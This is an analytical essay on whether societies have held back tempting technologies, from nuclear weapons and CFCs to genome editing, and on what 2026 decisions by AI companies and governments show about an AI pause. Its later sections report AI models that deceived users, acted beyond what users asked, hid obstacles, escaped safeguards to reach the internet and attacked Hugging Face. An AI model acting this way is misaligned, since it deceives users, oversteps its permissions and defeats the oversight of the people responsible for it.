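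The cases vary widely. England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people mistakenly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) listed about ten valuable technologies that she thought people had drastically slowed out of concern for safety or ethics. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. She also pointed to unintended delays. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. She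 concluded that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than most people think.

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, then began detailed case studies. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers only cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The researchers looked for cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work. As of October 2023, the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed only three investigated cases: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. Ozone-depleting chemicals, human genetic engineering and several kinds of weapon were on a list of plausible cases that nobody had yet examined.

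The sums at stake were large, but it is unclear who would have collected the money. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. But Pfizer, for instance, might have earned little extra by finishing its Covid vaccine two months earlier, because demand was not changing that quickly. Korzekwa considers this uncertainty about who would profit the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show people resisting a strong temptation.

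Neither collection can show how often restraint succeeds, because the researchers searched for cases of restraint and nobody counted the tempting technologies that people built. If there were 200 tempting technologies, 160 cases of restraint would be 80% of them, and if there were 20,000, less than 1%. The lists do disprove the claim that people never give up a useful technology if their entries are sound, though some are doubtful. Maas, for example, includes a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but the shoguns limited the manufacture of guns without getting rid of them, and farmers kept many to protect their crops.

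People also rarely abandon a technology completely. Maas credits treaties with ending America's Vietnam-era weather-control programmes. Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology*, which describes research by Zahar Koretsky, instead credits public outrage at the use of cloud seeding in the war. Adjusted for inflation, American spending on weather-control research and development fell from about $100 million a year in 1974 to barely $1 million in 2000. Yet people still seed clouds on a small scale to prevent droughts.

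### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon protects a government from invasion better than almost anything else it can acquire, and any industrial country with reactors and good engineers could try to build one. In *The President's News Conference* (1963), Kennedy feared that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. There are nine today, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026).

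Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly all the other countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons. International inspectors check that members don't divert material from civilian reactors. The inspectors missed a secret Iraqi programme in the 1980s and got wider powers as a result. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea joined but cheated, and it announced its withdrawal in 2003.

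Optimists compare the nine countries that have nuclear weapons today with the 25 that President Kennedy said in 1963 might get them. But Kennedy was warning of what could happen "unless we are successful", in answer to a question about a ban on nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban less than five months later. The low number today could mean that such agreements worked, or that Kennedy overestimated how many countries wanted the bomb. American alliances also contributed, because South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for protection and it pressed both to stop their weapons programs.

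The success rate also depends on which countries one counts. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek found that about 31 countries had at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 had started one and ten had acquired weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its own. About a third of the countries that explored a programme therefore acquired weapons, compared with 59 percent of those that started one.

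The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrained latecomers. It let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, and the world's stockpile grew to around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. The stockpile had fallen to 12,187 by January 2026, but SIPRI expects it to start growing again. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The nuclear record is good evidence that leading states can restrict access to a weapon for decades, which should encourage supporters of export controls on AI. It gives much less support to a pause in AI development, because a pause requires the leading states themselves to stop.

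### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 required even the countries that led in germ weapons to stop developing them. These weapons are cheap and could kill enormous numbers of people, but they are hard to aim and may infect the attacker's own side. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, partly because a country with nuclear weapons gained little from germ weapons. Any country that could make vaccines could have cheated, and the convention provided for no inspectors.

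The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Korzekwa calls the programme the best example he can think of where a government secretly did something widely considered unethical.

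Pessimists infer that a great power may sign a ban and use it as cover while its rivals disarm. Optimists reply that a treaty without inspectors was hardly a serious attempt, and that most other members seem to have kept their promise. Governments later negotiated for years to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss real cheating and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman described, so anyone who promises better inspection next time has to explain why states would accept it.

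### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light, but the industry resisted restrictions for more than a decade. Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) recounts how British scientists at first suspected that their instruments were broken, then reported severe thinning over Antarctica in 1985. NASA's satellites had also recorded the thinning, but software had marked the readings as errors. Industry resistance collapsed within two years of the British report, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

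A handful of large companies made most of the world's CFCs, but other countries could have started production and undercut them. The protocol discouraged this by restricting trade with countries outside it. Rabe (2026) notes that governments kept the threat of losing market access when they later extended the protocol to another group of chemicals. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* lists open trade, financial aid and technical advice as benefits of membership. The world has phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*.

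Illegal use of CFCs is easier to detect than a hidden AI training run, because CFCs escape into air that anyone can sample and a training run emits nothing so distinctive. From about 2012, factories, many of them in eastern China, used a banned CFC to make insulating foam. Scientists reported the unexplained emissions in 2018, Chinese officials cracked down, and most of the excess emissions had stopped by 2020.

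*How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery* (2025) calls the ozone layer the first and only planetary system that people have endangered and then started to restore. Optimists about governing AI cite this success, but pessimists point out that it is the only one. Pessimists add that the largest CFC producers could sell replacements. The history of methyl bromide, a pesticide covered by the same protocol, supports their view that replacements mattered. Strawberry and tomato growers had no equally good replacement for it, and governments delayed the phase-out.

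But replacements for CFCs still had to be developed. The American company DuPont dropped its research on them around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation seemed likely. The credible threat of restrictions helped produce the substitutes that then made those restrictions affordable. Limits on general AI might similarly push companies towards narrow models for medicine or engineering, although it is hard to see what could replace a machine that can do any job.

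### Heritable genome editing

Editing an embryo's genes changes the person it becomes and all of that person's descendants. The technique could prevent inherited diseases, and it might one day improve health or intelligence, so Grace thinks it would make a country more competitive. The gene-editing tool CRISPR is cheap enough for any well-equipped fertility clinic to try.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. The experiment became public because a journalist found records of the trial and He himself published videos about it, not because an inspector caught him. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

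Grace argues that countries have barely pursued the technology even though no treaty binds them all. She thinks people imagine coordination as grander than it needs to be. Almost nobody eats sand, because almost nobody would benefit, and almost nobody wears Victorian clothes in the street, because it would look odd. Likewise, even if their governments never meet, scientists can hold back from editing a baby's genes because they would lose their careers and freedom.

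A determinist can answer that the temptation to edit embryos was weak, as the Mechanize essay does about cloning. Couples can already avoid many inherited diseases by testing embryos and choosing an unaffected one. A country that edited embryos today would also wait about twenty years for the children to grow up, while an AI company can sell a better model within months. Others may also have edited embryos in secret, since the one known case came to light mainly because the scientist wanted credit for it.

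### Nuclear power

Each country decided for itself whether to use nuclear power, so France was not breaking any agreement when it built dozens of reactors while Italy banned them. Nobody can hide a nuclear power station. Nuclear power was attractive because it supplied electricity steadily with little air pollution. AI Impacts estimates that countries that held back have forgone $1 billion to $10 billion and lost 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.

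Safety oversight, as well as bans, held back nuclear power. Korzekwa writes that it made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Until about 1970, costs had fallen by a steady fraction each time total capacity doubled, as they do for most new technologies. Then regulation and protest reduced the number of plants, engineers got less practice, and costs rose. In this case, rules about using the technology also slowed its development. Korzekwa is very unsure whether the same would happen with AI, because a company might develop a dangerous system without selling it to anyone.

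Accidents strengthened opposition to nuclear power. Korzekwa calls events like Fukushima "warning shots" and notes that opponents still cite them decades later. But he also thinks the public can learn the wrong lesson. Many people took Chernobyl as proof that nuclear power should be abolished, when it was a better argument for building reactors responsibly.

People who want to restrain AI can point out that protesters and regulators defeated the nuclear power industry for decades. Their opponents can point to France or, like the Mechanize essay, to coal and gas. Those who fear too much restraint, as Barnett does, can cite the lost lives. Nuclear power is evidence that a democracy can slow itself down at considerable expense, but not that it could get its rivals to do the same.

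### Whether treaties work

Famous cases are a poor guide to how treaties usually turn out. Steven Hoffman and colleagues therefore reviewed the quantitative research on treaties in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They found 224 studies that had tried to measure treaties' effects, and they statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones. (*Lessons for COP30* describes this as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly how many treaties exist.)

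*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall, and some may have done harm. For example, studies found more child labour in countries after they signed the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, perhaps because repressive governments got diplomatic credit for signing and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

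Outside trade and finance, the only treaty design choice that showed promise was enforcement, through measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties tended to have less effect when more countries negotiated them, possibly because negotiators weaken the text until everyone can accept it. Effects were larger when researchers measured them from the date of signing than from the date a treaty became law, so the negotiations and the public promise may matter more than the legal obligation.

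The finding on enforcement is less likely to be a fluke because the researchers planned the comparison in advance in a published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. But it is still a correlation. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. If so, adding penalties to a treaty they mean to break would achieve little.

The same problem affects all such research. Treaties will look more effective than they are if countries join only the ones that suit them, and less effective if countries negotiate mostly about their hardest problems. The political scientists Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins tried to correct for this in 2005, in a dispute over one international monetary agreement. According to a summary by PoliSciData, they compared similar countries and still found a substantial effect.

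The review also left out treaties between only two countries, including the main American–Soviet agreements on nuclear weapons, which are the closest precedents for a deal between the United States and China. Its results still count against an AI treaty that relies on reporting and openness alone. They fit both the Montreal Protocol on ozone, which came with trade restrictions, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no real means of enforcement. A coalition that controlled the supply of advanced chips could copy the ozone model by selling them only to countries that kept the rules.

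### Why the record changes few minds

People who doubt that AI can be governed can explain away almost every past success in holding back a technology. They can say that CFCs had substitutes, that gene-edited babies take too long to grow up, and that the abandoned weapons would never have worked. More hopeful people can explain away the failures just as easily, by saying that governments sent no inspectors or didn't try very hard. Many of these explanations are correct, but someone who would have explained away either outcome learns nothing from the evidence.

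Comparisons are more useful when the rival explanations predict different results. If trade penalties alone had been enough, governments should have given up methyl bromide and CFCs at a similar speed. They gave up methyl bromide more slowly, as we would expect if substitutes matter.

Technologies that nobody built are also easy to overlook. Maas argues that people remember frightening new weapons and broken treaties, while abandoned designs end up in footnotes. When people do hear of one, they tend to assume that it was never practical and that governments would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas accepts that this is sometimes true. He attributes other cases to political instability or infighting between institutions, and only "a few" to treaties, public opinion or real concern about risk. These few are the most relevant evidence for AI, and there are far fewer than 160 of them.

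Early electric cars show how hard it is to tell whether people held a technology back or it simply worked poorly. Maas writes that electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s and declined because people came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. A more obvious explanation is that batteries held little energy for their weight. They still had much room to improve almost a century later, and their energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020. Culture may have contributed, since more demand would have paid for more battery research, but it would be odd to call the decline a decision to do without a good technology. Maas also lists the American military's decision in the early 1990s to drop a ten-year programme to build "machines that think". Given the computers of the time, the military seems to have acted out of disappointment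 rather than caution.

Grace suspects that people also have a habit of treating any force above zero as unlimited. If there is money in AI, they assume that nothing can resist the financial incentive, and if a delay cannot last forever, they count it as no delay. Someone who thinks this way will discount every case in this history, because none shows complete and permanent restraint.

A determinist can also dismiss past cases by saying that the societies which took unusual paths were not properly technological, and so don't count as evidence about technology. In *No True Scotland*, Maas considers five ways to distinguish properly technological societies from others and rejects them all.

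Monuments are a bad test because people without kings or cities built them too. Silbury Hill, a Stone Age mound in England, is about as old and as big as the Egyptian pyramids. Judging societies by their lasting works of art favours those that built in stone over those that built in wood. In the second century, the Kushan Empire raised a wooden tower at least 400 feet high in what is now Pakistan, but lightning eventually destroyed it. Judging societies by how well they treated people would exclude many inventive but brutal empires. Resilience is a poor test because simpler societies sometimes outlasted or defeated more advanced ones. Maas takes the last criterion, a contribution to the industrial revolution, most seriously. But historians disagree about whether that revolution depended on coal, printing, a large population or a culture of improvement, so they cannot agree on which earlier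 societies were on the way to it.

Maas's rule is to "rule technological civilizations in, not out", and then to weigh each case on its merits. This sensibly guards against discarding awkward evidence, but it doesn't settle how much each case should count. Maas agrees that we can probably learn more from recent societies similar to our own. An ancient people that managed without writing is evidence that technology can take different paths, but it shows little about whether two rival governments would both give up a machine that each knows the other could build.

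The argument about AI has the same form. In a footnote, Maas mentions "reference class tennis", in which one person compares AI to electricity, another to nuclear weapons and a third to social media. A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how a new one will turn out, and the choice of class can determine the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. There are hardly any cases of successful restraint among profitable general-purpose technologies such as electricity, but a good number among weapons of mass destruction. AI has features of both, so the fairest approach is to try several classes and report how much the answer changes.

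### Why ten cases may count as one

A long list of cases is also weaker evidence than it looks when the cases share a cause. Maas counts three missile-defence projects, Excalibur, Zenith Star and Brilliant Pebbles, among the weapons that the United States gave up. Giving them up was closer to one decision than to three, because the same government ran them under the same arms-control treaty with Moscow, they faced the same sceptics in Congress, and the end of the Cold War weakened the case for all of them.

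Suppose that ten cases each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of the view that a pause would work. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 58, enough to move the sceptic with a 0.24 probability to 0.95. If all ten resulted from a single decision, the combined ratio would be only 1.5, and she would move to 0.32. Most real lists fall somewhere between. A standard formula from statistics gives a rough idea of where:

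effective number of cases = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of cases and r is the average correlation between them. Ten cases with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones.

Grace's list has the same problem. Vaccine trials, human genetics and other research on people all come under similar ethics rules, which governments adopted partly in response to the same scandals. Korzekwa adds that the officials who apply these rules are blamed when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well. Several entries therefore reflect the same institution, and AI has no equivalent of it yet. The collections also overlap, so two lists that both include nuclear weapons and Excalibur aren't independent evidence.

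### Features that favour restraint

Several features recur in the successes, and some of them are missing from the failures, but there are too few independent cases to calculate how much each feature contributes. Maas names three that helped governments hold back on their own: a long development path with no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, and public dislike of the technology. He thinks all three are absent or weaker in AI. Korzekwa adds that nuclear power is a better guide to AI if powerful AI systems need large, easily tracked facilities.

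| Feature | Where it helped | How AI compares in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An adequate substitute | CFCs, nuclear power | Poorly: narrow models can replace only some uses |
| A slow or uncertain payoff | genome editing | Poorly: companies earn money from each new model |
| One institution in charge | American missile defence | Poorly: several companies and at least two governments compete |
| Public aversion, sharpened by accidents | nuclear power | Partly: concern is growing, but over a billion people use AI |
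| Cheating that outsiders can see | CFCs, nuclear power | Partly: large data centres are visible, but small clusters and algorithms are not |
| Few suppliers of an essential input | nuclear weapons | Well for advanced chips, poorly for algorithms |
| Penalties for staying outside | CFCs | Possible through the supply of chips, but no treaty provides for them |

The temptation to develop AI is a bigger obstacle to restraint than the difficulty of enforcing a rule. The reverse was true of genome editing, where enforcement was patchy but few people were strongly tempted. An AI treaty would therefore have to rely on inspection and penalties far more than scientists did when they shunned He Jiankui, unless leaders came to see the most powerful AI as a danger to themselves. Grace argues that building it would then have little appeal.

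How much restraint is enough also depends on the danger. Korzekwa points out that two nuclear power stations are perhaps twice as risky as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might threaten the whole world. Having nine nuclear-armed states is tolerable compared with the 25 Kennedy feared, but having nine uncontrolled superintelligences would be no better than having 25.

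## Tests of restraint among AI companies and governments

Since 2023, AI companies and governments have made enough decisions about whether to hold back that people debating AI governance no longer have to rely only on precedents such as CFCs and hydrogen bombs. Each decision should change minds only to the extent that optimists and sceptics would have predicted it differently. That depends on what the company or government gave up by holding back, whether its rivals did the same, how long the restraint lasted, and what other motives might explain it.

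By this method, the failure of the best-known call for a pause was weak evidence. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A month earlier, OpenAI had written in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the most advanced developers might "at some point" need to limit the growth of the compute used to create new models. The letter quoted this and said that the point had come. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Musk, but no major laboratory announced a pause, and Musk launched his own laboratory, xAI, that July.

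A sceptic would have predicted that the letter would fail, but so would most optimists, because it had no inspectors, penalties or government behind it. If optimists gave it a 10 percent chance of success and sceptics 2 percent, the likelihood ratio for its failure is 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, so the failure should hardly change anyone's mind.

The episode also shows how easily a company can seem to comply without changing its plans. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. The company was between large training runs, so it was already doing much of what the letter asked.

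### OpenAI's pauses and launches

OpenAI gave up more in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to TechSpot, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather evidence of alignment. OpenAI also suspended research in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent of compute. If that applied to everything OpenAI ran, the same chips would do about a sixth less work.

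A sceptic can reply that OpenAI had little choice, since a repeat of the attack might have ruined it. California sued in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Nearly everyone already believed that a company would pause after an accident that endangered the company itself.

The pause also left OpenAI free to sell what it had already built. Early in September, its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). That same month, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then two more models, Sol and Luna (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

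Commercial motives may have contributed. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had talked to his staff about a joint voluntary pause while OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Training less would benefit such a company by freeing chips to serve customers. Commercial motives are less able to explain the monitoring, since it makes the shortage worse.

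On September 28, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, head of safety systems Saachi Jain said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. An optimist would point out that OpenAI withheld a model it had expected to be a major improvement.

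But customers don't want an assistant that lies to them. Semafor had argued during the August pause that "safety is the product", because OpenAI would not last long selling unreliable models. Markets supply this kind of safety without any governance, so a sceptic would have predicted the decision almost as confidently as an optimist. The timing was also convenient. Beaumont (2026) noted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the decision came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

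OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned for an upgrade. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra but scored about the same on most alignment tests. In two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. Epoch AI judged it roughly level with Anthropic's best public model, so OpenAI had stayed at the frontier despite shelving the model's predecessor.

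OpenAI has also said in writing that its restraint depends on its competitors. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that a clause adopted in 2025 lets the company relax its own safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A sceptic will call this an escape clause, but an optimist can call it the policy of a company that would keep to a strict standard if everyone else had to. Both would learn more from whether OpenAI invokes the clause after a rival's careless release.

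### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay is a better test of restraint because no accident forced it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights. He calls six weeks very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, the delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead over an American rival but only about a tenth to a quarter of its lead over Chinese companies.

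A LessWrong reader, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic's pause might just be the point where it finished a round of pretraining and moved on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Nobody outside the company can rule this out. Another reader replied that because Anthropic had made its promise so publicly, someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Amodei says Anthropic now works with outside evaluators, who could settle the question by comparing the training schedules from before and after the decision.

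Politics might also explain the timing. A new Congress would take its seats in January, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes growing calls in Washington for new restrictions on AI. A company that expects regulation has a reason to look as if it can regulate itself. But Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before Amodei's announcement, and it is less obvious why it would tell its new shareholders that it was giving up part of its lead.

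Nobody had clearly matched the delay by early December. OpenAI had put off training its most powerful models in September, but Lotz reports that it did so after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. This is more ambitious than a six-week delay, but OpenAI gave up very little by proposing it.

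### Months and years

Optimists and sceptics can both cite Anthropic's delay because it is short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the optimist gives any halt a 99 percent chance of continuing through each month, and the sceptic gives it 90 percent. Once a halt has begun, they expect it to last as follows.

| Length of the halt | Optimist | Sceptic | Likelihood ratio if it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
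| Six weeks | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.2 |
| Six months | 0.94 | 0.53 | 1.8 |
| One year | 0.89 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| Three years | 0.70 | 0.02 | 31 |

A six-week halt would probably run its course under either hypothesis, so it hardly helps to choose between them. The sceptic would need a likelihood ratio of 2.2 to move from a probability of 0.24 to her threshold of 0.4, and that would take a halt of more than eight months. The early months may be even less informative than the table suggests, because the pressure to restart probably grows as rivals catch up.

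The delay shows that competition sometimes lets a frontier company stop, which few careful sceptics deny. Amodei thinks companies can slow down by months but calls a pause infeasible, and his company's conduct fits that view. It would fit Lifland's view just as well, since a government that wanted a long halt would have to start with a short one.

### Stronger models inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI also hold models far more powerful than any they sell. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who knew of the internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed anyone could safely release these models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

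Withholding a model restricts access to it but doesn't necessarily slow AI development. It may even speed development up if the company uses the model to build the next one, which is why Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait applies to research inside the company. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack.

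A company also has a commercial motive to keep its best model private, because rivals that can't use the model can't copy it by training on its answers. Some insiders favour keeping frontier models inside the companies and making money by selling products built with them. This reported restraint is therefore poor evidence that companies would accept a pause, although it suggests they will forgo some sales when they distrust a model. The employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety. They may be right, but worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

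### From calls to rules

The chief executives gave up very little by calling for slower development in September. Their calls came just days after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*), so they were also under pressure to respond. Ordinary employees may have risked more by speaking. Of the first 1,134 people to sign *Pacing the Frontier* in July, 267 withheld their names, presumably because some of them expected to face consequences.

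Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

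Fierce rivals agreed on common terms within three weeks, faster than many sceptics would have guessed. But none of the terms limits the speed of AI development, even though several of the companies had asked to slow down. Perhaps Trump would not accept a limit, or perhaps the companies didn't press for one.

Trump's administration restrains AI in other ways. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that in June it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with each customer approved individually. A government that refuses to slow the industry may still control who gets a particular model first.

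American states have gone further and passed laws. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to have safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but the audits don't begin until 2028.

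These laws are binding, unlike the White House accord. They are good evidence that a state can make AI companies disclose information, but much weaker evidence that it can make them slow down. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices met California's law and the European Union's code, and said its safety policy already went beyond the legal requirements. If so, the company gave up little by complying.

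The penalties are also small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. The law covers only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so that fine would be at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Bad publicity or a lawsuit might cost far more.

Opponents of the state laws have tried to override them. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the United States Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Supporters of a federal override have continued to seek one, and the vote did not settle whether Congress would pass a milder version.

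Anthropic's conduct was mixed. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state laws, and The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the company promised to rewrite that wording. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling". Critics can say that Anthropic changed its position only after it was caught. The leak also let them compare the company's private requests with its public statements, which is usually impossible.

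OpenAI has backed four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards for AI auditors. It also promised to argue for international ways to decide when development should "slow or stop". Barnett said he would expect lobbying from companies that truly wanted collective restraint, and these steps come closer to that than the September statements did. The bills would make companies easier to check, but none appears to limit the pace of AI development.

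### Washington, Beijing and Manchester

China's first response to the September calls was hostile. Its foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering" and a "Cold War playbook", according to a TechRadar feature also called *Pacing the Frontier*. Trump said the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. John Strand, a security consultant quoted in the feature, doubted that restrictions by any one company or country would hold until both governments and the main laboratories negotiated together.

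This does not prove that China will refuse to slow down. Amodei had combined the call with export controls and a warning about the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead, so Chinese officials may have been rejecting those terms rather than the idea of slowing down. An offer that bound American and Chinese companies equally would be a better test.

Later that month, the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account said that AI should stay under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written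 statement released after the talks.

The incident channel is the most concrete result, because officials can use it and outsiders may eventually learn whether they did. The channel doesn't limit AI, but a limit might follow it. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial nuclear test ban less than two months later, though neither step ended the arms race.

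On November 30, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will pursue it while chairing the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

Governments have often signed statements of this kind. At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, though the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration at the Paris summit in 2025. A Manchester Compact with many signatures would therefore be weak evidence that AI development can be governed, unless it also gave inspectors a right of entry. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before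 a British AI law. A domestic law would be stronger evidence of his government's intentions, because it would bind companies whether or not other countries agreed.

### Observations that would tell more

Other events would separate the two beliefs better. The table gives invented chances of seeing each one within the next two years.

| Observation | Chance if a pause would work | Chance if it would fail | Likelihood ratio |
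|---|---|---|---|
| A company withholds an unreliable model for a few weeks | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| A company delays a sound, profitable model by six months and a rival matches it | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 |
| An inspection finds a violation the company had hidden, and a heavy penalty follows | 0.4 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| The United States and China each admit the other's inspectors to a large data centre | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 |
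| A company speeds up a launch because a rival has delayed | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A matched delay would be informative because it would cost both companies money and neither could explain it as fixing a bad product. Seeing one would raise the sceptic's probability that a pause would work from 0.24 to about 0.65. Two years without a matched delay would lower it only to about 0.18, because even an optimist would not have counted on seeing one.

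An inspection that found a hidden violation would show that inspectors could detect cheating and that someone was willing to punish it. Inspections that find nothing are ambiguous, since the companies may be honest or the inspectors may be bad at their job. The size of the penalty matters too, because a company that treats a $1 million fine as a business expense has not been restrained.

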